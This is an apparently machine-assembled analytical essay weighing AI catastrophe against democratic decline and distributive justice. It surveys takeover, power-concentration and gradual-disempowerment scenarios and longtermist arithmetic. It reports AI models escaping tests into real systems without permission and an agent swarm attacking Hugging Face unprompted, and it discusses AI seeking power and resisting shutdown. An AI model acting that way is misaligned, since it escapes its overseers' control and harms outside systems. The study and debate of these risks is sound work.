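# Whether AI catastrophe should take priority over democracy and wealth distribution

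## What the ranking claim says and where it came from

People who build, study and regulate artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether preventing an AI catastrophe should take priority over older political problems, such as weakening elections and unfair distribution of wealth. Some put preventing catastrophe first, some put the political problems first, and others reject ranking such problems by urgency. The dispute took roughly its present shape in May 2023, when leading AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement about human extinction. It returned in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, and accused the company of gambling with human lives.

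In its strongest form, the claim is that AI may soon bring down the institutions that elections, rights and redistribution depend on, so preventing this should come first. An election needs a state able to count votes and hand over power. A right needs a court whose orders people obey, and a pension needs a treasury with an economy to tax. If these institutions fail, people lose the vote, the right and the pension together, along with the ordinary means of winning them back. The argument is addressed to people who care a great deal about democracy and a fair distribution of wealth, and they can accept it without caring any less about either.

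Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has defended something close to its first step. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he warned in January 2026 that superhuman AI would cause civilisation-scale damage unless people intervened quickly and sensibly. He also thought it "deeply unclear" whether humanity's social and political systems were ready for so much power.

The argument depends on four terms. An AI catastrophe is harm from AI on the scale of mass death, loss of human control over society, or the collapse of the institutions people depend on. This includes both human extinction and a world in which nearly everyone survives but wages, courts and public order collapse. Institutional collapse is the failure, within years, of the political, economic and social arrangements that keep order, provide income and settle disputes. The speed matters because sudden failure, unlike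 slow decay, may leave no time for repair.

Democratic decline means the weakening of fair elections, rights, checks on government and citizens' influence over decisions. A country's democracy can decline a long way while its hospitals, banks and tax offices keep working, so decline differs from collapse even where one leads to the other. Distributive justice is the question of how people ought to share wealth, income and opportunity. Anyone who says that a policy sets back distributive justice has therefore assumed some answer to that question, and people who agree that present shares are unfair often disagree about what fair ones would be.

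### Three meanings of "priority"

The word "priority" causes more trouble than any of these terms, because people use it for three different kinds of order.

Lexical priority is a strict order in which no gain on the second aim can justify any loss on the first. The name comes from the dictionary, where every word beginning with A precedes every word beginning with B. The usual Olympic medal table also works this way, ranking a country with a single gold medal above one with thirty silvers and no gold, and counting silvers only between countries level on gold. A government that gave AI catastrophe lexical priority would accept any loss of democracy in return for any reduction in the chance of catastrophe, however small. Democracy and wealth distribution would affect its choice only between policies with exactly the same chance of catastrophe, which hardly ever exist.

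Weighted priority is looser, because one aim counts for more but enough of the other can outweigh it. Tenants often choose a flat this way, caring most about rent but paying somewhat more to take an hour off their daily commute. A weighted order can't guide a decision until somebody states the weights. Suppose a person thinks a catastrophe is a thousand times as bad as one country's slide into autocracy (an arbitrary figure). That person should accept a slide that is certain to happen if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points, and refuse it if it cuts the chance by less.

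Priority at the margin is the claim that the next dollar or hour does more good on one problem than on another, regardless of which is larger overall. A leaking roof is worse for a household than a dripping tap, but once the owner has paid the roofer, the next twenty dollars may do the most good if spent on a new washer for the tap.

Two people can therefore seem to contradict each other when they do not. A safety researcher might say that AI catastrophe is the more important problem, while a voting-rights lawyer says that another million dollars would do more good in election law. Both could be right, because the researcher is making a weighted claim and the lawyer is making a claim about the margin. They disagree only if they give different answers to the same question, such as where that million should go.

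Switching between the meanings can also make an argument look stronger than it is. If extinction would be far worse than a stolen election, that is a good reason to give extinction a heavy weight. But to justify cancelling an election, one would need either a lexical order or a heavy weight plus evidence that cancelling the election would lower the risk enough.

### What people rank, and who does the ranking

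A ranking has consequences only when someone is allocating a scarce resource. In this dispute, these resources are mostly public attention, law-making, money and careers, which work quite differently from one another.

When the AI researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in September 2026, his posts had reached more than 100 million people by the next day, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Attention can shift that quickly, but it is less clear that attention to one danger reduces attention to another, as critics assume when they call talk of AI catastrophe a distraction.

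Law-making is slower, and its capacity is more strictly limited. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. He writes that AI models could hardly write a sensible line of code four years earlier, and that they now do most of the programming at the leading AI firms. A legislature with time for only one large technology bill in a session has to choose. Careers are even more limited, since most people have only one.

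Governments, foundations, companies and individuals all rank problems, and a sensible ranking for one may be a poor one for another. A researcher can spend a career on AI safety without harming elections, because other people run them. A government cannot leave that job to someone else. It can also compel people, so if it puts catastrophe first, it may restrict their rights as well as move money. Foundations are freer than either and can look for problems that everyone else has neglected.

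At a company, the aim that competes with safety is often commercial. MPR News reported that shortly before Coxon left, Anthropic had promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension." Taken literally, this is a lexical rule that puts safety before speed, but it doesn't rank either against democracy or the distribution of wealth.

### From the 2023 statement to the warnings of September 2026

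The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the statement in May 2023. Its signatories said that making human extinction from AI less likely should be "a global priority alongside" work on other dangers to whole societies, and gave pandemics and nuclear war as examples. Those who signed included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to extinction risk from AI, describes these three as the most cited living scientists in the field.

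The statement calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a" priority rather than "the" priority, and places it "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war rather than "above" them. It doesn't mention democracy or inequality, and it addresses only extinction, which is one part of what "AI catastrophe" covers. A person could have signed it while believing that democratic decline deserves as much effort, or more. The statement is evidence that eminent scientists took extinction seriously, but it doesn't support giving AI catastrophe absolute priority over other goals.

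Bensinger and colleagues go much further. They expect human extinction if anyone uses anything like today's methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity. They call for governments to respond rapidly and aggressively. Readers who remember the 2023 statement as a demand that AI come before everything else may be thinking of positions like this one.

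Within the week, Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan replied, questioning whether avoiding extinction from AI was an urgent priority and asking for more weight on risks they considered more urgent.

By the summer of 2026, recent events supported the warnings. Anthropic and OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, disclosed within about a week of each other that some of their models had escaped from tests and entered real computer systems without permission, according to MPR News. Coxon resigned on 8 September. He was 27 and had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a very large body of data. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

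Coxon's case was narrower than that line suggests. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, summarised him as thinking the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. In his account, researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would go faster if they stopped. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also held that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such systems. This is a democratic complaint as much as a safety one, so the dispute is hard to describe as one between safety and democracy.

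In another post, Coxon wrote that his colleagues who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Marcus (2026) reproduces the reply in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. Hubinger wrote of the chance that AI kills everyone, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

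Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reported that Hubinger considers current risks low and that the figure applies to a future without proper safeguards. The second qualification is not in the post, and it matters because a 10% overall chance of extinction is much more alarming than a 10% chance if nobody puts safeguards in place. Either way, Hubinger gave a probability for one outcome and did not compare it with any other, so anyone who cites the number in support of the ranking has to supply the comparison.

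Others in the field also issued warnings. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, now saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) attributed the reach of Coxon's posts to timing. According to Lambert, people had warned about AI risk for years with little effect, but the year's security incident and mathematical breakthroughs had made the public more receptive. Lambert also observed that the views that reached the wider public were among the most extreme, with moderate probabilities of mass extinction. The collapse of institutions, on which the ranking claim mostly depends, got much less attention.

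The weekend after the resignation, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the fullest of the September statements. It argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

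The plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common standards and limits on pace among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei hoped the extra time would allow for public deliberation as well as technical safety work.

In a November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. Under a lexical priority, the benefits could count only to break a tie. Amodei counts both the benefits and the danger of authoritarian power, so his priority is weighted. He still gives catastrophe heavy weight, since he says that Anthropic would stop if it came to think safe AI impossible. The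 essay also outlines legislation, including risk assessments, audits and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which moves the argument from what people should worry about to what governments should compel companies to do.

Critics answered on democratic grounds. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but asked whether the industry should police itself. Karpf also pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Marcus thought Coxon was well placed to describe what people at the two companies believe, but saw less reason to trust their judgement about the wider world. Marcus also thought a decade of extinction talk had mainly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, and that this concentration of power was itself highly dangerous. If Marcus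 is right, putting catastrophe first has already done some of the political damage that advocates of doing so want to prevent.

Whether the ranking claim holds depends on which scenario "AI catastrophe" refers to, how bad and how likely it is compared with democratic decline or an unjust distribution of wealth, and how much people lose by acting later instead of now. It also depends on whether one problem causes the other, what more money, work and attention would achieve on each, who may set the order, and what that order would permit them to do.

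## Separating the scenarios that "AI catastrophe" covers

People who fear an AI catastrophe have quite different events in mind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three possible endpoints. Extinction means that every human dies. In an irreversible collapse of civilisation, some people may survive, but humanity permanently loses the capacity to rebuild. In permanent disempowerment, people may stay alive and even prosperous, but they lose any meaningful influence over where civilisation is going and any realistic way of regaining it.

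Someone who fears extinction can sensibly ask whether preventing it should come before protecting democracy. The question makes much less sense for someone who fears disempowerment, because losing influence over collective decisions is a large part of losing democracy. The ranking therefore depends on whether, in a given scenario, damage to democracy and wealth distribution helps cause the catastrophe, is part of it, or follows from it.

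### Sudden takeover by AI systems

In the best-known scenario, an AI system seizes control. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this kind of danger "decisive" risk, meaning the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes human extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover.

The usual argument for it rests on two ideas that the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed. The orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so a highly intelligent system won't necessarily have good ones. The instrumental convergence thesis is that systems with very different goals would find the same intermediate steps useful, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off.

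Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It acquires more computing power to plan better, which helps it gain control of factories and energy supplies. If people try to switch it off, it has a reason to stop them, because it can't make paperclips while off. Each round makes the AI more capable and leaves people with fewer chances to intervene. Kasirzadeh points out that the story assumes a single superintelligent system, infrastructure connected closely enough for disruption to spread, and nothing in the wider world that counteracts the AI.

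These are large assumptions. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that a capable AI need not seek power, and that even a worldwide disaster would not automatically kill everyone, because people live in many places and some would adapt. Anyone who argues that AI would cause human extinction therefore has to explain why attempts to intervene would fail and why survivors could not recover, with separate evidence for each.

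In this scenario, the loss of democracy comes at the end. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares a sudden takeover with the Chilean coup of 11 September 1973, which ended 46 years of democratic rule. Six months earlier, President Salvador Allende's coalition had won 44% of the vote in congressional elections, up from 36% in 1970, but this support did little to protect him once the armed forces turned against him. In the AI version, a system coordinating its actions remotely would seize power instead of the generals, perhaps with hardly any warning.

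A takeover of this kind could end both democracies and dictatorships, however their wealth was distributed. Preventing a takeover is a different aim from preserving democracy, so a person can coherently give it priority.

### Rapid institutional collapse

Institutions could also fail while AI systems go on obeying people. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) argues that a fixation on keeping AI under control hides an older political problem, which is how everyone else controls the people who control AI. He illustrates this with an episode of the animated series *Love, Death & Robots* in which a superintelligent yoghurt offers to solve America's problems and ends up ruling the country. He suggests that the yoghurt stands for the people who will control AI rather than AI itself. He accepts that losing control of AI is a danger but objects to treating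 it as the only one.

He explores what he calls a tail risk, an unlikely but extremely bad outcome. In this scenario, three processes, which he calls amplifiers, would turn a disruption of the labour market into the breakdown of the political and economic order.

**Economic concentration turns into political power.** Governments want AI badly, partly because the West and China are competing for power and partly because they need growth to pay for pensions and health care. (The US Treasury put the country's unfunded commitments over 75 years at $79.5 trillion.) So they exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, help finance them, and protect their models as state secrets. With cheap capital and light regulation, the companies can buy energy suppliers, chip makers and other businesses. Their customers also come to depend on them. Once a firm has cut its staff and rebuilt its operations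 around an AI model, the AI company can raise its price and take much of the firm's profit.

AI companies then gain political power too. As people lose their jobs, income tax revenue falls just when more people need benefits, so governments have to strike a deal with the AI companies over revenue. The companies could also deny their models to a firm they disfavour, or to a whole country, which would have the effect of a national strike.

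This amplifier depends on whether the leading companies have a "moat", an advantage that competitors can't cheaply copy. Carvalho thought a world without moats had become more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable, inexpensive open model in January 2025. He expects less concentration in such a world, though a few firms could still dominate the applications built on the models.

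**Elites stop needing workers.** In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, European elites gave up some wealth and power because they feared revolt and needed healthy, educated workers for their factories. Even a feudal lord depended on his steward, butcher and blacksmith. If AI and robots could do the work and the fighting, elites would lose their material reason to support public schools, hospitals or a universal basic income, whether or not AI companies could keep out competitors. Carvalho imagines a family that converts its car factory to make robots, which grow the family's food and do its housework. The family no longer sells cars or pays cooks, so the state has no transactions to tax.

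Ordinary people would meanwhile find it harder to object. Carvalho cites research showing that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these purchases quell it. He also expects AI-generated virtual worlds to distract many people from politics. Those who hope everyone will live comfortably on a basic income assume that democratic institutions would survive these changes, which Carvalho doubts.

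**Human productivity falls.** The human standard against which forecasters measure AI could drop, though they usually treat it as fixed. Google DeepMind's AlphaCode matched the median entrant in coding competitions, and its second version, released in 2023, beat 85% of entrants. A school pupil who reads about this has less reason to learn to code. If enough pupils decide not to, the same program might outperform 95% of the next generation without improving. Firms would then adopt it more widely, which would discourage more pupils.

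The damage could also spread. People who leave one task to AI may get worse at related tasks, learners may gain less because their classmates and colleagues are less skilled, and areas of mass unemployment may have fewer role models for diligence and punctuality. This is a long-run projection, and Carvalho acknowledges considerable evidence that AI currently makes people more productive in customer support, diagnostic medicine and software development.

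He finds the closest precedent in the devastation of indigenous societies by colonialism. Colonial governments confiscated land and children and attacked rituals, hunting and ancestral political institutions. With their social structures damaged and their role models gone, many communities could neither join the new economy nor keep up ways of life that had lasted thousands of years. The comparison shows that whole societies can lose abilities quickly. It is a weaker guide to AI, because colonisers used force, and it is hard to know how much these communities would have lost if they had faced only competition from better technology.

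The loss of democracy and extreme inequality appear early in Carvalho's sequence, and they are much of what makes the ending so bad. His remedies are therefore political, including competition policy that limits economic control, choosing some legislators by lot, and separate AI systems for advanced countries outside the United States. Preventing this catastrophe would involve a lot of work on democracy and distribution.

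A rapid collapse could begin even in a country with fair elections and a generous welfare state. If a swarm of AI agents took over the internet, as Amodei fears, banks and public services might fail there. Any loss of democracy would then result from the collapse, so it would make sense to put prevention first.

### Extreme power concentration

The abilities that would let a disobedient AI seize power would also be useful to whoever controls an obedient one. In the 80,000 Hours career-advice profile *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar considers a future in which a handful of people make all the important decisions. Power is already very unequal, since almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. But it is still more widely spread than it would be in that future, as no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much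 as 1%.

One of the three routes Hadshar describes is a power grab. Coup plotters today need many people to take part, but an AI workforce could remove that need. A head of state might have military AI systems trained to obey him personally instead of the law. An insider might give a model a secret loyalty, which could then pass to later models it helps build. Attackers with a large advantage in hacking could take over another country's systems. Mature democracies have almost never had coups, but elsewhere a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power, because they persuaded the rest of the army not to intervene.

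Another route is economic. Governments now have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy, contented people work more and pay more tax. If AI companies supplied most of the revenue, that reason would disappear. Elections might continue, but they could be too infrequent to have much influence while AI was changing the economy so fast.

A single country or company might outgrow the rest of the world. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains how a small lead could widen if growth keeps accelerating. Suppose two economies follow the same path, with one a year ahead of the other. The leader is only about 7% larger while output doubles every ten years, but twice as large once output doubles every year.

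The remaining route is to interfere with public understanding. Most people would have good reason to oppose such a concentration of power, so anyone seeking it would benefit if the public could not see what was happening. Companies might keep their best systems secret, and events might move too fast for people without those systems to follow. AI advisers could be subtly biased towards the companies that built them. Lobbyists could use AI to design a separate campaign for every member of Congress. Hadshar doubts that this would be enough alone, but it would make the other routes easier. Those routes also help each other, since wealth buys political influence and control of a government brings opportunities to get rich.

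Much of this is speculative, as Hadshar says, and the experts she consulted disagree about which route matters most. Rival developers might catch up with the leader. People who hold power today, including voters, would fight to keep it if they could tell what was happening.

Milder forms of the problem already exist, in democracies as well as dictatorships. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) examines six AI systems in countries ranging from the United States to China. It describes cases where officials used administrative data for law enforcement and political punishment, and where human oversight failed because users did not comply with it. This is evidence that AI can weaken checks on government in a democracy, but it falls far short of showing that a few people could come to rule the world.

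In this scenario, the loss of democracy is the catastrophe. Almost everyone would lose any say in the decisions that shape their lives, even if the rulers were kind. The effect on wealth distribution is less certain, because the rulers might choose to make everyone rich. Yoshua Bengio, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, has called the power that a few people would have by controlling superhuman AI "a blatant contradiction with the very principle of democracy" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025).

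Someone could still reasonably hold that preventing a permanent, worldwide loss of democracy matters more than stopping democratic decline in one country, but this ranks a large loss of democracy above a small one.

The difference between this scenario and an AI takeover also matters for policy. Having only one AI developer might make an AI takeover less likely, because the developer would have less reason to skimp on safety, but it might also make rule by a few people more likely. Hadshar replies that there are other ways to manage the risk of takeover, and that some measures help with both risks, such as audits that reveal whether anyone has tampered with an AI system's objectives. Where reducing one risk would increase the other, "catastrophe first" is no guide to policy unless its supporters specify which catastrophe they mean.

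### Gradual disempowerment

Human influence could also fade without a coup or a crash. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) begin *Gradual Disempowerment* by asking why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. The other, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true, is that these systems have needed human labour and thought, so they could not neglect people entirely.

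AI could remove people's influence over the economy one job at a time. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of American GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. A firm that replaces its workers with cheaper AI gains an advantage, and its competitors have to do the same or lose business. As wages shrink, so does people's ability to influence what the economy produces.

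The same could happen to culture. Destructive ideologies have so far needed living followers, which limited the harm they could do before they died out with the communities that held them. AI systems could keep such ideas in circulation without human followers.

States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers sometimes refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier" states, which are funded by income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. A state funded by taxes on AI companies, with automated police and administration, would be in a similar position. It might still hold elections, but politicians would rely on AI systems to advise them, draft their laws and explain existing law, and voters would have little influence over the result.

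Kulveit and colleagues warn that the obvious remedy, taxing the profits from AI and sharing them out, shifts the burden onto the state. Citizens would come to depend on the government for their income just as the government stopped depending on them for taxes. A country could therefore distribute income more fairly while its people lost power over their government.

Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today, but AI systems control a growing share of resources and make more and more of the decisions. This is a catastrophe only if losing influence is catastrophic in itself. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, which could end in extinction.

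None of this requires an AI system to disobey anyone. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* also says disempowerment could happen even if people prevent AI systems from seeking power, but reports disagreement about how serious the problem is. Research on how people use AI today offers only indirect evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations with AI for "situational disempowerment", which affects individuals, and distinguishes it from the more permanent, structural kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It suggests the two are linked because people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work drifts away from what their human members value, important work will drift away from those values too.

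Kasirzadeh describes another slow route, the "accumulative" hypothesis, in which many smaller harms from AI build up and weaken society until some event causes a sudden collapse from which it can't recover. Her example is set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake images and propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and people who no longer trust their governments or one another fail to organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into wars.

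In this example, eroded democracy and extreme inequality help cause the catastrophe, because they leave society too weak to survive a shock it might otherwise have withstood. Kasirzadeh concludes that it is a mistake to separate "social" and "existential" risks, as Geoffrey Hinton did in 2023 when he said his worries differed from those of Timnit Gebru, a critic of present-day AI harms. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to argue that many people in AI safety have too narrow a view of how a catastrophe could happen.

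One objection is that humanity has survived the collapse of earlier civilisations. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. That connectedness explains how damage could spread but not why recovery would be impossible, and the world did recover from the worst disruption of the pandemic.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that both slow scenarios treat technology as the force that drives history and people as onlookers. They include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out resistance, although English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike over AI in 2023. Jedlička thinks skilled professionals may be better placed to organise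 than earlier displaced workers were. Not every country would follow the same path. The European Union has strong traditions of worker protection and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control of the economy, so a "global and permanent" loss of influence would have to happen under very different institutions.

"Social singularity" is his term for an upheaval that people cause because they expect advanced AI, and that changes how AI develops. It may happen before advanced AI exists. The upheaval might stop the slide into disempowerment, or might entrench disempowerment if governments suppressed the revolt.

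Jedlička's critique gives good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth and uniform, but it is a weaker argument against disempowerment itself, which he does not rule out. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt but expect that AI-equipped security forces could predict and prevent it. Much therefore depends on whether people resist while employers and governments still need them. Free elections, independent unions and the right to protest would make resistance easier.

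### Where the order makes sense

One aim can take priority over another only if achieving the first would not automatically achieve the second. Preventing an AI takeover is separate from protecting democracy in this sense, because a country could avoid a takeover and still become a dictatorship. The same is not true of preventing extreme power concentration, because a world that avoided it would necessarily have kept some democratic control.

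The test is less clear-cut when democratic decline is only a cause of the catastrophe. Someone who fears Kasirzadeh's blackout and wars can coherently say that avoiding them matters more than democracy does for its own sake. But they would be unwise to neglect democracy, because doing so would make the blackout harder to survive.

| Scenario | Speed | Role of democratic and distributive loss | Is "catastrophe before democracy" a coherent order? |
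|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover by AI systems | Abrupt | Consequence | Yes |
| Rapid collapse after an attack on infrastructure | Years or less | Consequence | Yes |
| Rapid collapse as Carvalho describes it | Possibly within years | Cause and content | No |
| Extreme power concentration | Sudden in a coup, slower through economic forces | Content, with unequal wealth also a cause | No |
| Gradual disempowerment as Kulveit and colleagues describe it | Slow | Content | No |
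| Accumulated harms as Kasirzadeh describes them | Slow build-up, sudden end | Cause | Yes, but neglecting democracy makes the catastrophe more likely |

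## Weighing how bad each outcome would be

Ranking AI catastrophe above democratic decline or an unfair distribution of wealth requires judging how bad each would be, and people judge this in incompatible ways. Someone who adds up lives and welfare will judge a rigged election by the harm it causes, while someone else will think rigging it is wrong even if nobody ends up worse off.

### The longtermist argument

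Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, because so many lives may lie there. The longtermist argument for putting extinction first goes like this:

1. It would be an enormous moral loss if future generations never existed.
2. If humanity survives, the expected number of future people is vast.
3. People can act now to lower the chance of extinction, at least slightly.
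4. When the stakes are very high and no serious duty stands in the way, people ought to choose an action with close to the highest expected value.
5. So even a small cut in the chance of extinction should come before large gains for people alive now.

An action's value is the amount by which it cuts the chance of extinction, multiplied by the value of the future that extinction would destroy. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of well-targeted spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI, meaning one that permanently destroys humanity's potential. (Their critic David Thorstad quotes the estimate in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025).) Counting only the roughly 8 billion people alive today, that chance is worth up to 80,000 lives. If the future could hold 10³⁰ people, it is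 worth 10²⁵ lives.

In 1984, the British philosopher Derek Parfit argued that extinction would be far worse than other disasters. He thought a war that killed everyone would be many times worse than one that killed 99% of people, because it would also prevent all future lives.

This is a problem for the ranking claim, which mostly concerns the collapse of institutions. If AI brought down governments and economies for two centuries and people then rebuilt them, nearly all of the future would remain, so the longtermist sum would add little to the ordinary reasons for preventing the collapse. It adds a great deal only when the loss is permanent, and in that case a permanent worldwide dictatorship might count for almost as much as extinction.

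### Thorstad's challenge

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants the moral premises for the sake of argument and questions what longtermists assume about risk. Many of them think the risk is very high, including Toby Ord, who puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad argues that a high risk usually weakens the case for reducing it, contrary to what most people would expect.

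If each century of human life has the same value, v, and humanity faces the same chance of extinction, r, in every century, the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. The future is then worth four centuries of human life if the risk is 20% a century, and 999 centuries if it is 0.1%.

Suppose a programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged. It raises the chance of getting through the century by f × r, and a world that gets through is worth v/r, counting the present century. The programme is therefore worth f × r × v/r = fv, which doesn't depend on r. A higher risk gives the programme more to remove, but it also shortens the future that the programme saves. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is worth as much as halving it from 2% to 1%, and removing all of this century's risk is worth one century. Cutting it by a trillionth is worth a trillionth of a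 century, which may be less than lifting several people out of poverty.

More generous assumptions add less value than one might expect when the risk is high. If the Nth century is N² times as valuable as this one, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 49,950 present-day centuries when the risk is 0.2% per century, but only 4.5 when it is 20%. If every century is equally valuable and the risk is 20%, even a programme that cut the risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of a century.

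Thorstad thinks longtermists' best reply is the "time of perils" hypothesis. On this view, humanity is living through a short, unusually dangerous period, and people who get through it will face very little risk from then on. The table gives his results, in centuries of human life, for a 10% cut in this century's risk from a starting level of 20%.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% a century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
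|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

He compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with a person who has the same chance every day for a year. The first has good reason to spend heavily on survival. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

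Thorstad thinks the usual arguments that the dangerous period will be short are weak. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, but gives few details of how. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's model, richer societies spend more on safety until the risk dwindles. But the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while the risks that most worry pessimists come from new technology. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Thorstad doubts that a superintelligence able to control all life on Earth would be stopped by "a few stubborn Martian colonists".

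In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that matters most here, that advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period by managing the other risks. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online reply to Thorstad, adds that AI may be a danger people face only once. An asteroid could strike in any century, but if people survive the arrival of superintelligence, or if it turns out to be impossible, much of the risk from AI may disappear. The reply gives a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. This estimate was explained as "Just my subjective judgement" when a reader asked why it wasn't 0.5% or 50%.

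The reply also accepts that some risk might persist unless one benign AI system gained a permanent advantage over all its competitors. If so, the long, safe future that makes the longtermist sum so large might depend on the kind of unchecked power that defenders of democracy want to prevent.

Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, argues that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high, so nobody needs to believe in the time of perils. How much this helps depends on how safe the later period would be. One per cent of the largest figure in the table is 1.6 centuries, which is sixteen times the value without a time of perils but not astronomical. If the later risk fell to one in a billion per century, the same cut would be worth 16 million centuries, and 1% of that is 160,000 centuries.

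Thorstad answered that longtermists have to justify the 1% probability. Their argument requires risk to be very high now, fall within a few centuries by perhaps a factor of 10,000 or more, and stay low for a million years or longer. He added that anyone can invent scenarios with huge stakes, such as a future in which everybody must listen to Christmas carols forever, which he would give a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Chappell replied that Thorstad must defend his own starting probabilities too, and that people sensibly insure their homes against fires they don't expect.

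A commenter on Chappell's essay also supported his case by working out that risk doesn't have to fall very fast. If a civilisation that reaches its Nth century has about a 1 in N chance of dying out during it, the expected length of its future has no upper limit. Thorstad's fixed rate of risk is therefore a strong assumption, but so is the assumption that risk keeps falling for ever.

The number of future people is also in dispute. Thorstad has argued that longtermists overestimate it, since birth rates have fallen below replacement as countries have grown richer. In the discussion that followed Mathers (2025), *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that people might create vast numbers of digital minds. This would support the large estimates, but if most of the value lies in digital minds, human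 extinction need not destroy it. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that utilitarians at AI companies, who want to maximise total wellbeing, might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs. A utilitarian can reply that AIs may never be capable of wellbeing, but that is an uncertain factual claim and so a weak basis for putting human survival first.

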